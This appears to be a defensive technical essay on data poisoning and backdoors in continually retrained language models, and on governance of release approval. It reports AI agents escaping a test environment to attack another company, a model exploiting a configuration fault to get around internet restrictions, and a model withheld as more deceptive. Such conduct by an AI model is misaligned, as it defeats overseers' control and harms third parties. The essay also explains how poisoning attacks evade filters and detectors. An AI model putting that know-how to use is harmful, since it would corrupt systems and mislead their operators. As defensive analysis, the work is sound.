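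Other methods test claims about the training data. A model usually predicts examples it has just trained on better than similar examples it hasn't seen, so an auditor can check whether a checkpoint shows this difference on the declared data. This might reveal that a trainer had replaced a large part of the dataset, but is unlikely to detect an addition as small as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

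With secure hardware, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads, runs the software in a protected area called an enclave, and signs a statement about what ran, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. With suitable software, the statement can also include the hashes of the training data and the finished checkpoint. The chip carries out ordinary training, so the method isn't limited to small models, but a large run would need protection across every chip and the connections between them. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the enclave.

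The NSA guidance recommends enclaves for processing data, and C2PA lets a model's record include a signed statement about the device and software that produced it. Chaudhuri and colleagues considered enclaves for a narrower task, running a model's tests and signing the scores.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a checkpoint came from a particular dataset and training program without revealing the data or the weights. The trainer converts the training calculation into equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. The auditor can check the proof quickly without trusting the trainer's computer, but producing it takes far more computation than the training. If proving took even a thousand times as long, a five-hour run would need nearly seven months, so the method isn't practical for a large language model retrained several times a day.

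### Accurate records of dishonest data

Hashes help against some of the attacks on web data described in the NSA guidance, but not all. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired addresses and put different pictures there. Controlling enough data for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset. If the dataset's publisher recorded a hash of each original picture, the replacements won't match.

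The other attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages twice a month. An attacker can insert false text shortly before Wikipedia makes a copy, so that the copy includes the text before an editor removes it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A hash of the published copy does not prevent this attack, because the copy already contained the false text when Wikipedia published it.

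Accurate records don't stop dishonest feedback, just as they don't stop the Wikipedia attack. In Hillel and colleagues' attack, the record of each vote could show the right account, time, prompt and answer. Even if the training system also reached SLSA level 3, a second run reproduced the checkpoint exactly, and a zero-knowledge proof confirmed every calculation, the model would still learn from the attacker's votes. The NSA guidance makes a similar point about C2PA's records for media, which give context about where content came from but can't by themselves show whether it is "true".

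Chaudhuri and colleagues discuss a paid rater who deliberately encourages wrong answers. They argue that provenance lets a company measure the effect once somebody discovers the manipulation. The discovery has to come from another source, such as a test, a complaint or a confession.

Records can also limit an attack that nobody has discovered. An attacker who spreads poisoned examples over many rounds can stay below a per-round limit. If every example has an account identifier, the operator can add up each account's contributions over months and stop using its data once the total gets too high. An attacker can open new accounts to reset the total, so the protection depends on how well the operator can link accounts belonging to the same attacker.

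## Checks on a new checkpoint before release

Signatures and training records don't keep poisoned data out, so an operator also has to check the data before training, limit how much the data can change the weights, and test the finished checkpoint.

### Limiting and delaying each source's data

Capping each source's share of the training data can lower the ν/(1 − ν) ceiling on a centroid detector's shift. Suppose a coding assistant trains on 100,000 examples per round and accepts at most 20 from any account. An attacker with ten accounts can supply at most 200 examples, or 0.2% of the total.

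That may still be too many. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, whatever the size of the dataset, so a percentage cap gives little protection against backdoors. A cap per round also needs a limit on each account's running total, because 20 examples in each of 33 rounds add up to 660 a week.

The attacker's share of the data on a single subject also matters. If the round contains only 300 honest examples about a rare programming language, 200 hostile ones would make up 40% of the data on that language. A tighter cap for rare subjects would help, but a few experts may have written most of the honest examples, and the cap would discard much of their work.

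Holding new data back for 24 hours, as Kloft and Laskov suggest, gives the operator time to close fraudulent accounts, hear complaints about a supplier or notice a burst of similar votes, but it helps only if someone uses the time to check. With a release every five hours, the delay also means training on data nearly five releases old, which suits reinforcement learning badly. Delaying only the data from new accounts would keep the rest current, though an attacker could get around this by opening accounts months in advance.

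### Removing outliers

Another common precaution is to discard training examples that look unlike the rest. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage an attacker can still do to a simple classifier behind such a filter. Their filters remove examples that lie too far from the average of their class. The attacker can add any examples that pass, up to a fraction ε of the amount of honest data. For any model θ, define:

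U(θ) = average loss on honest data + ε × loss on the worst example that passes the filter

Training finds the model with the lowest total loss, so the loss on honest data after an attack can't exceed the minimum of U(θ). This bound is low if some model does well on the honest data and tolerably on everything the filter lets through. It is approximate because it assumes that the model performs about as well on new data as on its training data and that the filter doesn't distort the honest data much.

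For a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, the bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 7%, even with 30% poisoned data. A classifier that sorts IMDB film reviews into positive and negative was much easier to attack. Adding 3% poisoned data raised its error rate from 12% to 23%. The digits have 784 features and the reviews almost 90,000, many of them irrelevant words, which gives an attacker more room to build harmful examples that look normal.

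Those figures assume that the filter uses the true average of each class, but a real operator has to estimate the averages from data that may include poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues did this with 30% poison, the attacker shifted the averages and pushed the error rate on the digits to 40%. With 5% poison or less, the filter still gave good protection. An operator who retrains repeatedly should therefore fit the filter to data that outsiders couldn't influence, and avoid refitting it to each new batch. However, as the world changes, a fixed filter rejects more and more of the honest examples that the operator is retraining to learn from.

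### Attacks built to pass the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five kinds of filter, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of every class. The filters stopped all the existing attacks they tested, so they designed three new attacks to evade them. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron email dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

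One technique was to place many poisoned examples close together. A filter that removes examples without near neighbours will keep a tight cluster, even if it is far from all the other data. For the classifiers in these tests, the researchers proved that an attack that repeats just two distinct examples, one per class, can be as effective as one that uses more.

Another trick was to choose a bad model in advance. Training settles where the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so the attacker looks for poisoned examples whose gradients cancel those of the honest data at the bad model's weights. The attacker can also choose poisoned examples that the trained model will fit well, so that a filter for badly fitted examples won't remove them. On the Enron data, one such attack took 27 seconds to reach an error rate of 17%.

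The attacker in the main experiments knew all the honest training data and the test set, which few outsiders would. The attacker also targeted linear classifiers and tried to lower their overall accuracy, a drop the operator's tests would probably reveal. The results show that an attacker who coordinates many ordinary-looking examples can get past a filter that judges each example by how unusual it is, but they don't show that filtering is useless.

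### Testing whether an example does harm

Nelson tested a defence called "reject on negative impact", which judges an email by its effect on the spam filter instead of its appearance. The operator trains one filter without the email and another with it, then compares their accuracy on a quiz set of emails with known labels. In the tests, the operator repeated this with three pairs of training and quiz sets, with 100 emails in each set. To set the threshold, the operator first measured the effects of 50 trusted emails, then rejected any email whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median.

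This check rejected all the dictionary emails that had made SpamBayes unusable, along with about 3% of ordinary mail. When trained without the rejected emails, the filter recognised 87% of spam instead of 80%, but its accuracy on legitimate mail fell from 98% to 95%.

The defence worked much less well against focused attacks, in which the attacker tries to block one particular email by sending spam that contains many of its words. This spam mainly harms the target email, which the operator has no reason to include in the quiz, whereas a dictionary email harms many quiz messages at once. The defence would also let through a backdoor, because the quiz doesn't contain its trigger, and the batches of an accumulative attack, because they do no visible harm when they arrive.

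Retraining a language model once per example would be far too expensive. An operator could instead train with and without each large supplier's data, which would take one extra run per supplier. That might expose a bad supplier, but it would not expose 200 votes spread over many accounts.

### Separating poison from drift

*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) explains why drift detectors cannot easily distinguish poisoned files from genuinely new ones. Some detectors check for a rising error rate, which a correctly labelled poisoned file need not cause. Others compare whole groups of data, so a few poisoned files can go unnoticed among many that have genuinely drifted.

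Yudin and colleagues' alternative is to add random noise to each file's features and watch the classifier's output. If the file contains a trigger, the noise should break it and change the output sharply, whereas the output for a file that is merely new should change less. The noise has to be strong enough to break a trigger but not so strong that it disrupts everything. They report promising preliminary results on network traffic and Android malware.

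The method assumes the model already contains the backdoor, because otherwise the noise has nothing to break. In a gradual attack, it might therefore help catch later batches of poisoned data, but not the first.

### Limits during training

An operator can limit the influence of one example by shrinking any gradient longer than a set length C before averaging. In a batch of B examples, each then moves the weights by at most βC/B, where β is the learning rate. If an attacker supplies a share ε of every batch, the direct effect of the poison over T updates is at most:

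T × β × ε × C

The per-update limit slows an attack, but the total change it allows grows with every update. To restrict the total, the operator can penalise distance from a frozen reference model, as DPO and KTO do. This works over many rounds only if the reference stays the same, because making a new frozen copy every round lets the model move a little further.

Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation) sometimes made classifiers easier to attack, because the classifiers became less able to fit the poisoned examples. In the classifiers they tested, an example stops affecting the weights once the model fits it comfortably, so poisoned examples that the model can't fit keep affecting them.

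Robust averaging reduces the influence of extreme contributions. Suppose nine groups of accounts each propose a change to one weight. Seven honest groups propose 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.0, and two hostile groups each propose −50. The average of all nine is −10.3, but the median, the middle value, is 0.9.

The hostile groups could also get a median of 0.9 by proposing 0.7, which looks normal. The result is 0.1 too low in every round, and the shortfall accumulates unless honest data push the weight back. Using a median also excludes honest minorities, such as the users of a rare language. It also requires a separate gradient from every group, which takes 14 GB per group for a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes per weight.

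### Fixed and rolling baselines

After training, the operator has to decide which earlier version to compare the new checkpoint with. Suppose a hypothetical coding assistant answers 90% of its test questions correctly, and its release gate rejects a checkpoint only if it scores more than 0.5 points below the previous version. If every release loses exactly 0.5 points, every release passes, and after 40 releases the score is 70%. At one release every five hours, this takes a little over eight days.

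The operator can't reject every version whose score falls, because scores vary by chance. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, and on 2% of them one of two equally good versions is right and the other is wrong. Their scores would typically differ by about 0.45 points, so allowing a fall of at most 0.5 points would wrongly reject about four of the 33 releases each week. With 10,000 questions, the typical difference falls to 0.14 points, and the same limit would almost never cause a false alarm.

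A fixed baseline catches the slow decline. If the limit is 88%, 2 points below the original 90%, the gate would reject the fifth release. But it also flags changes the operator wants. If a software library renames its commands, the old test will mark the updated model's correct answers as wrong. A fixed baseline can also become too lenient. If legitimate training raises the score to 95%, an attacker can lower it by 7 points before it drops below the limit.

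An operator can combine the two kinds of baseline in several ways. The table applies each to the same hypothetical assistant.

| Method | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apply both limits: 0.5 points below the previous version and 2 below the original | Rejects release 5 | Wanted changes also use up the 2 points |
| Let staff replace the fixed baseline after reviewing what has changed | Rejects release 5 until staff approve the change | Staff time; monthly replacement could allow 24 points a year |
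| Compare with the best score so far | Rejects release 5; after a rise to 95%, rejects anything below 93% | A lucky score raises the standard and causes false alarms |
| Add up the falls, subtract 0.1 per release, never go below zero, and stop above 2 | Rejects release 6 | A steady fall of 0.1 never trips it but costs 3.3 points a week |
| Train a second model on trusted data only and compare the two | Shows whether the decline depends on outsiders' data | Up to twice the training; trusted data may be out of date |

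The first two methods together are a sensible minimum, because staff have to approve any large accumulated change. The operator can also choose a different baseline for each kind of test. A fixed baseline suits tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests and checks security certificates, since those behaviors shouldn't change from week to week. A rolling baseline suits questions about current software, provided someone keeps the answers up to date.

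Only the second model helps much in distinguishing drift from an attack. Running it once a day instead of every round would cut the cost by about four-fifths, but an attack could then continue for a day before the comparison.

### What the tests miss

Even a well-chosen baseline can't reveal a change that the tests don't measure. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within roughly 2.5% of the accuracy of models trained on the same data without the poison. A gate based on that average would have passed most of the backdoored models.

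On one of the four tests, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, some scores moved by up to 10%. Backdoors that stopped the model from refusing harmful requests lowered the score, while those that made it write negatively tended to raise it, so an operator should investigate unexplained rises as well as falls. But Hughes and colleagues could see these shifts clearly because they had a matching clean model for comparison. An operator would have to train one.

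Testers can't realistically find a trigger by trying random phrases, because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 119 trillion three-token phrases. The trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. *ToxScreen* includes models that write negatively about one famous person whenever a prompt concerns that person, however the prompt is worded. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that a model can pass standard safety tests and still turn harmful when the prompt mentions a certain year. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and others that activate when someone fine-tunes the model.

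Some changes appear without a trigger but go unnoticed because nobody thought to test for them, such as the increase in Composer's clarifying questions. The operator can look for these changes by giving the old and new versions the same 10,000 real prompts and measuring many features of the replies, such as their length, the tools called and the software packages recommended. If the share of replies recommending one package rose from 2% to 4%, the change would be about eight times the usual random variation.

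Tracking many features produces false alarms, however. If the operator tracks 1,000 features and investigates any that move by more than three standard deviations, two or three will cross that threshold by chance in each release, or about 90 a week. Also comparing each version with one from a month ago would help find slow changes, but would double the number of comparisons.

### Distance between weights

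An operator can also measure how far the weights have moved since an earlier checkpoint. A very large jump deserves investigation, but a slow attack may barely change this distance.

Suppose each clean update moves the weights by 1 unit in an unrelated direction, and poison adds 0.05 units in the same direction every time. After 40 updates, the clean changes partly cancel and add up to √40, or about 6.3 units, while the poison adds up to 2 units. The total distance is √(40 + 4), or about 6.6 units, which is only 5% more than without the attack. After 400 updates, which take 83 days on a five-hour cycle, the poison would contribute as much as the clean changes and the distance would be 41% larger. Even that wouldn't prove an attack, because clean updates can also drift in a constant direction.

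Where a model's weights changed can reveal more than how much they changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token by how strongly the weight changes acted on it. The raw ranking was nearly useless because two unrelated clean models produced similar rankings (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore measured how unusual each token's score was compared with its scores in several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The top-ranked token was then part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models.

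Two attackers defeated the method. One left the layers the method reads untrained and filled them with random changes. The other trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, without weakening the backdoor or reducing ordinary accuracy. Both had to control the training, so someone who only supplies data couldn't copy them directly. This makes the method more promising for an operator's own retraining than for models downloaded from strangers. However, the operator would need clean updates for comparison, and a long-running attack may have contaminated the recent ones.

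Khilar doesn't claim that the method works on models much larger than a billion parameters. The paper cites a related method whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. There are also mathematical proofs that someone who constructs the weights of certain networks directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The proofs leave open whether an attacker who has to plant the backdoor through training data can do the same.

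### Backdoor scanners in 2026

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, since backdoored models tend to leak their poisoning examples. It then scores short pieces of this text as possible triggers. A real trigger draws an unusual amount of the model's attention and makes its output much more predictable. The search is easier because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

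According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. At a 20% false alarm rate, an operator with 33 releases a week would face six or seven false alarms weekly. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed outputs and less well on varied ones, such as insecure code.

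Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about. They tried about 24,000 tokens in turn and measured how often each one produced that behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests, but the test was easier than a real search because the researchers always included the trigger among the candidates. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger and instead produced jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training. In one backdoored model, 97% of the random tokens caused the unwanted behaviour, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative.

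*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases about deployment in a model whose backdoor trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to narrow the search for the trigger.

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded a programme on backdoors starting in 2019. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach, but that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. Microsoft's results suggest that the second conclusion is too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed phrases and produce fixed outputs, though it still looks about right for triggers based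 on a topic or a situation.

The programme also found "natural" backdoors, which models develop by accident when they learn a misleading shortcut. A positive scan is therefore a reason to hold back a checkpoint, but it doesn't prove that anyone attacked it. A clean scan doesn't prove that the checkpoint is safe either.

### Staged release and monitoring

The operator can limit the harm from an undetected fault by giving the new checkpoint to a few users before everyone else. For Cursor's Tab model, 1% of one hour's traffic is about 167,000 requests. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 would appear about 17 times in those requests, but a backdoor that only the attacker can trigger would probably not appear.

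The operator should randomly choose the users who get the new checkpoint first, so that attackers can't volunteer, and shouldn't rely on user ratings alone to decide whether to continue. The stages also have to fit the release schedule. On a five-hour cycle, an hour at 1% of users and another at 10% would take up two-fifths of the cycle, and most of the new feedback during those two hours would be about the old checkpoint.

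Monitoring continues after full release. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) proposes comparing replies with a fixed set of safe ones and regularly asking questions with known answers. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, so all its errors were missed backdoors. If half the test cases were backdoored, it missed 15% of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in controlled tests, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity predicted when it was about to misbehave with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Both methods need tests on gradually poisoned models before an operator relies on them.

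### Rolling back

In the three days that OpenAI took to begin withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, an operator on a five-hour cycle would complete 14 more rounds of training on top of the fault. Reloading the previous version would therefore not be enough, and the operator needs a procedure that also deals with the data and the checkpoints made since:

1. Stop retraining, so that no new checkpoint inherits the fault.
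2. Save the suspect checkpoints, their data and the logs for the investigation.
3. Choose a checkpoint from before the first poisoned update.
4. Run the current tests on it, because it may lack a recent security fix or fail to work with newer software.
5. Release it in stages, with a new version number and signature.
6. Set aside the data from users of the suspect checkpoints, remove the hostile source, and then resume training.

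The operator should practise this before an emergency, using an actual old checkpoint, because a stored model is of little use if nobody can still run it.

Software can start a rollback faster than a person can, but if a surge of complaints is enough to trigger one, a group of users could coordinate complaints to restore an old version with a weakness they know. An automatic rollback should instead depend on how the model does on the operator's own test questions, while a person checks whether the complaints are genuine.

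## How an organisation approves a retraining

Test results often don't settle whether to release a model, especially when one measure improves and another gets worse. People also have to decide whether to retrain at all, which data and rewards to use, and who can stop a run or withdraw a model. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a useful case because the company explained how it decided to launch the update and why it regretted the decision.

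### Good numbers and uneasy testers

At the time, OpenAI checked each candidate model in four ways. Staff ran tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and experienced model designers talked to the model at length in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, a small number of ordinary users tried the model.

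Engineers had tested several changes separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. The combined update also did well on the test suites, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and no launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

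OpenAI had to choose between the figures and the testers' impressions, and launched because the user trial had gone well. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on the same kind of user reaction as the new reward. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback, and a brief trial has the same bias. The testers, by contrast, judged the model partly against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour.

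The rollout ran from Thursday to Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing a system prompt is much faster than replacing a model, but it also affects every user, so someone should have the authority to approve the change at short notice.

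OpenAI then changed its approval process. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a launch, and the company promised to act on testers' judgement even when user trials look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial that users could opt into.

The promise to act on testers' judgement matters most as a defence against data poisoning, because an attacker who had manipulated the votes could have produced the same combination of good scores, high ratings and vague unease among testers.

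There is some evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than the previous one and more inclined to act without permission. But this decision was easier than the one in 2025, because the reviewers had test results to support it.

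### Who decides what

Separation of duties means no single person can take a change from proposal to release. For a frequently retrained model, five roles would cover the main decisions.

| Role | Decides | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Which sources may enter training, and how much each may supply | Start a training run |
| Trainer | How to train, using the approved data and rewards | Edit the release tests or approve the result |
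| Test owner | What the release tests measure and where the limits are | Train the model |
| Approver | Whether users receive the checkpoint | Approve an update they helped to make |
| Duty officer | Whether to stop a run or withdraw a checkpoint | Restart it alone |

A small company can give one person two roles, as long as the trainer and the approver are different people.

Software has to enforce the division between trainer and approver. The release service should hold the signing identity and sign a checkpoint only when it has an approval from someone who doesn't appear in the training record. The approval must contain the checkpoint's hash, or a trainer could get one checkpoint approved and release another. The testing system should send results directly to the approver, so that the trainer can't leave out the bad ones.

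One person should be able to stop a run, but restarting it should require two people. OpenAI tightened its rules after July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The pause could therefore come an hour after detection, a fifth of the way through a five-hour retraining round, but the rule at least has staff pause the activity when they are unsure.

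IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into shared infrastructure, so teams don't each have to install their own off switch. This should also make it harder for one team to disable.

The power to stop an update can also be abused. Someone who knows a weakness in the current checkpoint could keep stopping the update that fixes it. A second person should review every stop within, say, a day.

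### The evidence file and the decision

The approver needs an evidence file that explains what has changed and whether the checkpoint passed. It should contain the signed training record and a list of differences from the last version a person reviewed. It should also give the test results against both baselines, the largest sources of new data, and the checkpoint to restore if something goes wrong. The file should quote testers directly, because a summary such as "minor concerns about tone" can hide a serious doubt.

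The decision record is a separate document that lists the hashes of the checkpoint and the evidence file, the approver's name, the reasons, any conditions, and the approval's expiry date. It also includes any objection the approver overruled, and why. In the GPT-4o case, it would have included some testers' unease and the company's reason for going ahead, which was that users liked the model. Writing this down might not have changed the decision, but it would have made clear that the launch depended on the user trial.

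### Which updates need a person

An operator that releases a model every few hours can sort updates into tiers. Similarly, some regulators accept change plans agreed in advance.

| Tier | Typical update | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Same sources, rewards and code, with every test within its limit | Software, under rules that people have approved |
| Single review | A new data supplier, a changed filter, a tester's objection, or cumulative change above an agreed limit | One approver from outside the training team |
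| Full review | A new reward signal, a new group of outsiders who can influence training, or a change to the tests or tiers | A panel in which any member can refuse |

Software should assign the tier by comparing training records, because trainers may underestimate their own changes. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Staff choosing the tier might well have called the update routine, but software would have found a reward signal that the previous version didn't have. The tier should also apply to the combined update, since each change had looked harmless on its own.

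The software should measure cumulative change from the last version a person approved, for the same reason a release gate needs a fixed baseline.

A retraining that makes the model much more capable also belongs in the full-review tier. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this. A capability threshold wouldn't catch most poisoning, because poisoning need not make a model more capable.

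### One update from proposal to release

Suppose a coding assistant retrains every five hours and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. The trainer proposes an extra reward for code that is still in the user's project a day later. This looks like a better measure of quality, because people often accept a suggestion and then delete it.

The data owner agrees but limits each account to 20 examples per round. The trainer starts from the live version, version 300, and produces a trial checkpoint. The release service finds a new reward in the training record and sends the trial checkpoint to full review, while routine updates continue with the old reward.

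The trial checkpoint solves 90.6% of the test tasks, up from 90%, and its safety results haven't changed. But the test owner finds that one little-known software package appears in 4% of its replies to real prompts, up from 2%. Two testers also remark that the assistant is oddly keen on the package.

A reviewer from another team, whose job is to argue against the release, traces the increase to 40 accounts opened in the same week. Each kept within its limit, but together they supplied 800 examples. The trainer repeats the run without them, and the package's share falls to 2.1%. This shows that the accounts caused the increase, but not whether they belong to an attacker or to honest users, such as students on the same course.

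The panel doesn't need to know this to refuse the trial checkpoint, because it decides that no group of 40 accounts should be able to double a package's share of recommendations. It then approves the new reward for 14 days, on condition that the data owner limits how much any group of related accounts can contribute.

The review took two days, and the live version is now number 309. Releasing a checkpoint trained from version 300 would discard nine rounds of updates, so the panel has approved the reward code and the data rules instead of a checkpoint. The trainer uses them to produce version 310 from version 309. Before releasing version 310 to a few users, an approver checks that its results, including the package's share, match those of the repeated trial.

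The next updates can pass as routine. After 14 days, or about 67 rounds, the approval expires and the panel compares the current version with version 309. If the panel finds nothing wrong, the new reward becomes a permanent part of the routine process.

### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a more demanding form of evidence file. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to decisions about both developing and deploying AI systems, and counts fine-tuning as development.

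In a safety case for retraining, a company might claim that no group with fewer than 1% of the accounts can noticeably change the assistant's advice within 90 days. It could support this claim by showing that it limits each account's data, links accounts that belong to the same person, and compares every version with one from three months earlier. Each part needs its own evidence, such as the results of a simulated attack by company staff. If someone shows that the company can't reliably link accounts, the case no longer supports the claim, even if every recent version has passed its tests.

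In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that such cases are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

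*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the approval rules in more detail. A member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. The company must have a plan to pause every affected run immediately if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case.

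These rules would improve how organisations approve retraining, but OpenAI wrote them mainly for models that cheat on their tasks or escape their sandboxes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the rules cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They include automated and manual review of the training data, which could catch crude poisoning.

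It is also unclear what counts as one run when training never stops. Treating every five-hour round as a new run would require 33 safety cases a week. If the whole sequence counts as one run, a single case could cover months of updates, so it would need an expiry date and a limit on cumulative change.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI says the new requirements slow releases.

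### Insiders and compromised approvers

Separate roles protect against a dishonest trainer only if the approver is honest and controls their own account. Suppose a company has three approvers, and each has a 2% chance of having their account stolen in a given year. If any one of them can release a model, the chance that a thief gets that power is 5.9%. If a release needs two of the three, the chance falls to about 0.12%, provided the thefts are independent. Requiring all three would reduce it much further, but one absent approver could then delay an urgent fix.

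A veto gives less protection than required approval if silence counts as consent. Someone who has stolen one account could submit a harmful change at night, and it would go through if nobody objected in time. The release service should wait for explicit approvals for any change above the routine tier.

The calculation is also wrong if all three approvers log in through the same compromised service, or if one executive can pressure all of them. thezvi criticises OpenAI's guidelines for placing the vetoes at one level of management, and would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff.

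DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, based on messages seen by The New York Times, gives an example of schedule pressure. Two employees warned executives that the company wasn't adequately monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

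Reviewers who can only advise are in a weak position. OpenAI says that under its Preparedness Framework, an advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders make the final decision, and the board oversees it. The new vetoes would give some reviewers more power, but their independence also depends on whom they report to.

Reports disagree about how OpenAI organises its safety work. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that existing teams had taken over the risk assessors' work, while OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders in these areas reported to the head of safety. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the small newsletter aidatumpoint, says that safety and research now share a vice president who answers to the chief research officer. If that is right, the people who train a model and those who can veto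 it may ultimately have the same boss. A company can show that its reviewers have real power by recording how often they refuse a release and what happens afterwards.

Outside assessors are harder to pressure. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026 and will give them access to resources such as checkpoints, source code and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information from its reports if it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the plan but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. A model retrained every five hours would go through more than 580 rounds in four months, so its assessors would have to examine the process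 and a sample of releases.

### Agents that write and run training jobs

AI agents now do some of the work of training models. OpenAI recommends using them to clean training data, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's automated investigators examine alerts from the monitoring system. According to IT之家, employees can give internally deployed models access to code repositories and internal infrastructure. With enough of this access, an agent could write training code and start a run.

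Each agent should have its own account so that the training record shows which changes it made. Its permissions should be narrower than those of the engineer who gave it the task, and that engineer should remain responsible for the result.

Two agents built on the same model don't provide separation of duties. If poisoned feedback has trained a coding model to favour insecure code, an agent that uses that model to review the training software may well favour it too. A company should keep an older version of the model for reviews and replace it only after a full review. If it replaced the reviewing model every five hours, the reviewer would change along with the model it is meant to check.

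Agents may also exceed their instructions. On September 20, 2026, one of OpenAI's models used a configuration fault during training to get around internet access restrictions, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Releasing a checkpoint should therefore require something an agent can't operate, such as a hardware key that a person has to touch. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which would stop an agent from editing the log to hide what it did.

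### Approving several releases a day

The obvious objection is that human approval becomes a formality. Reading 33 evidence files a week, at half an hour each, takes only 16.5 hours, but the files arrive day and night. Keeping one approver on duty for all 168 hours of the week requires at least four or five full-time employees.

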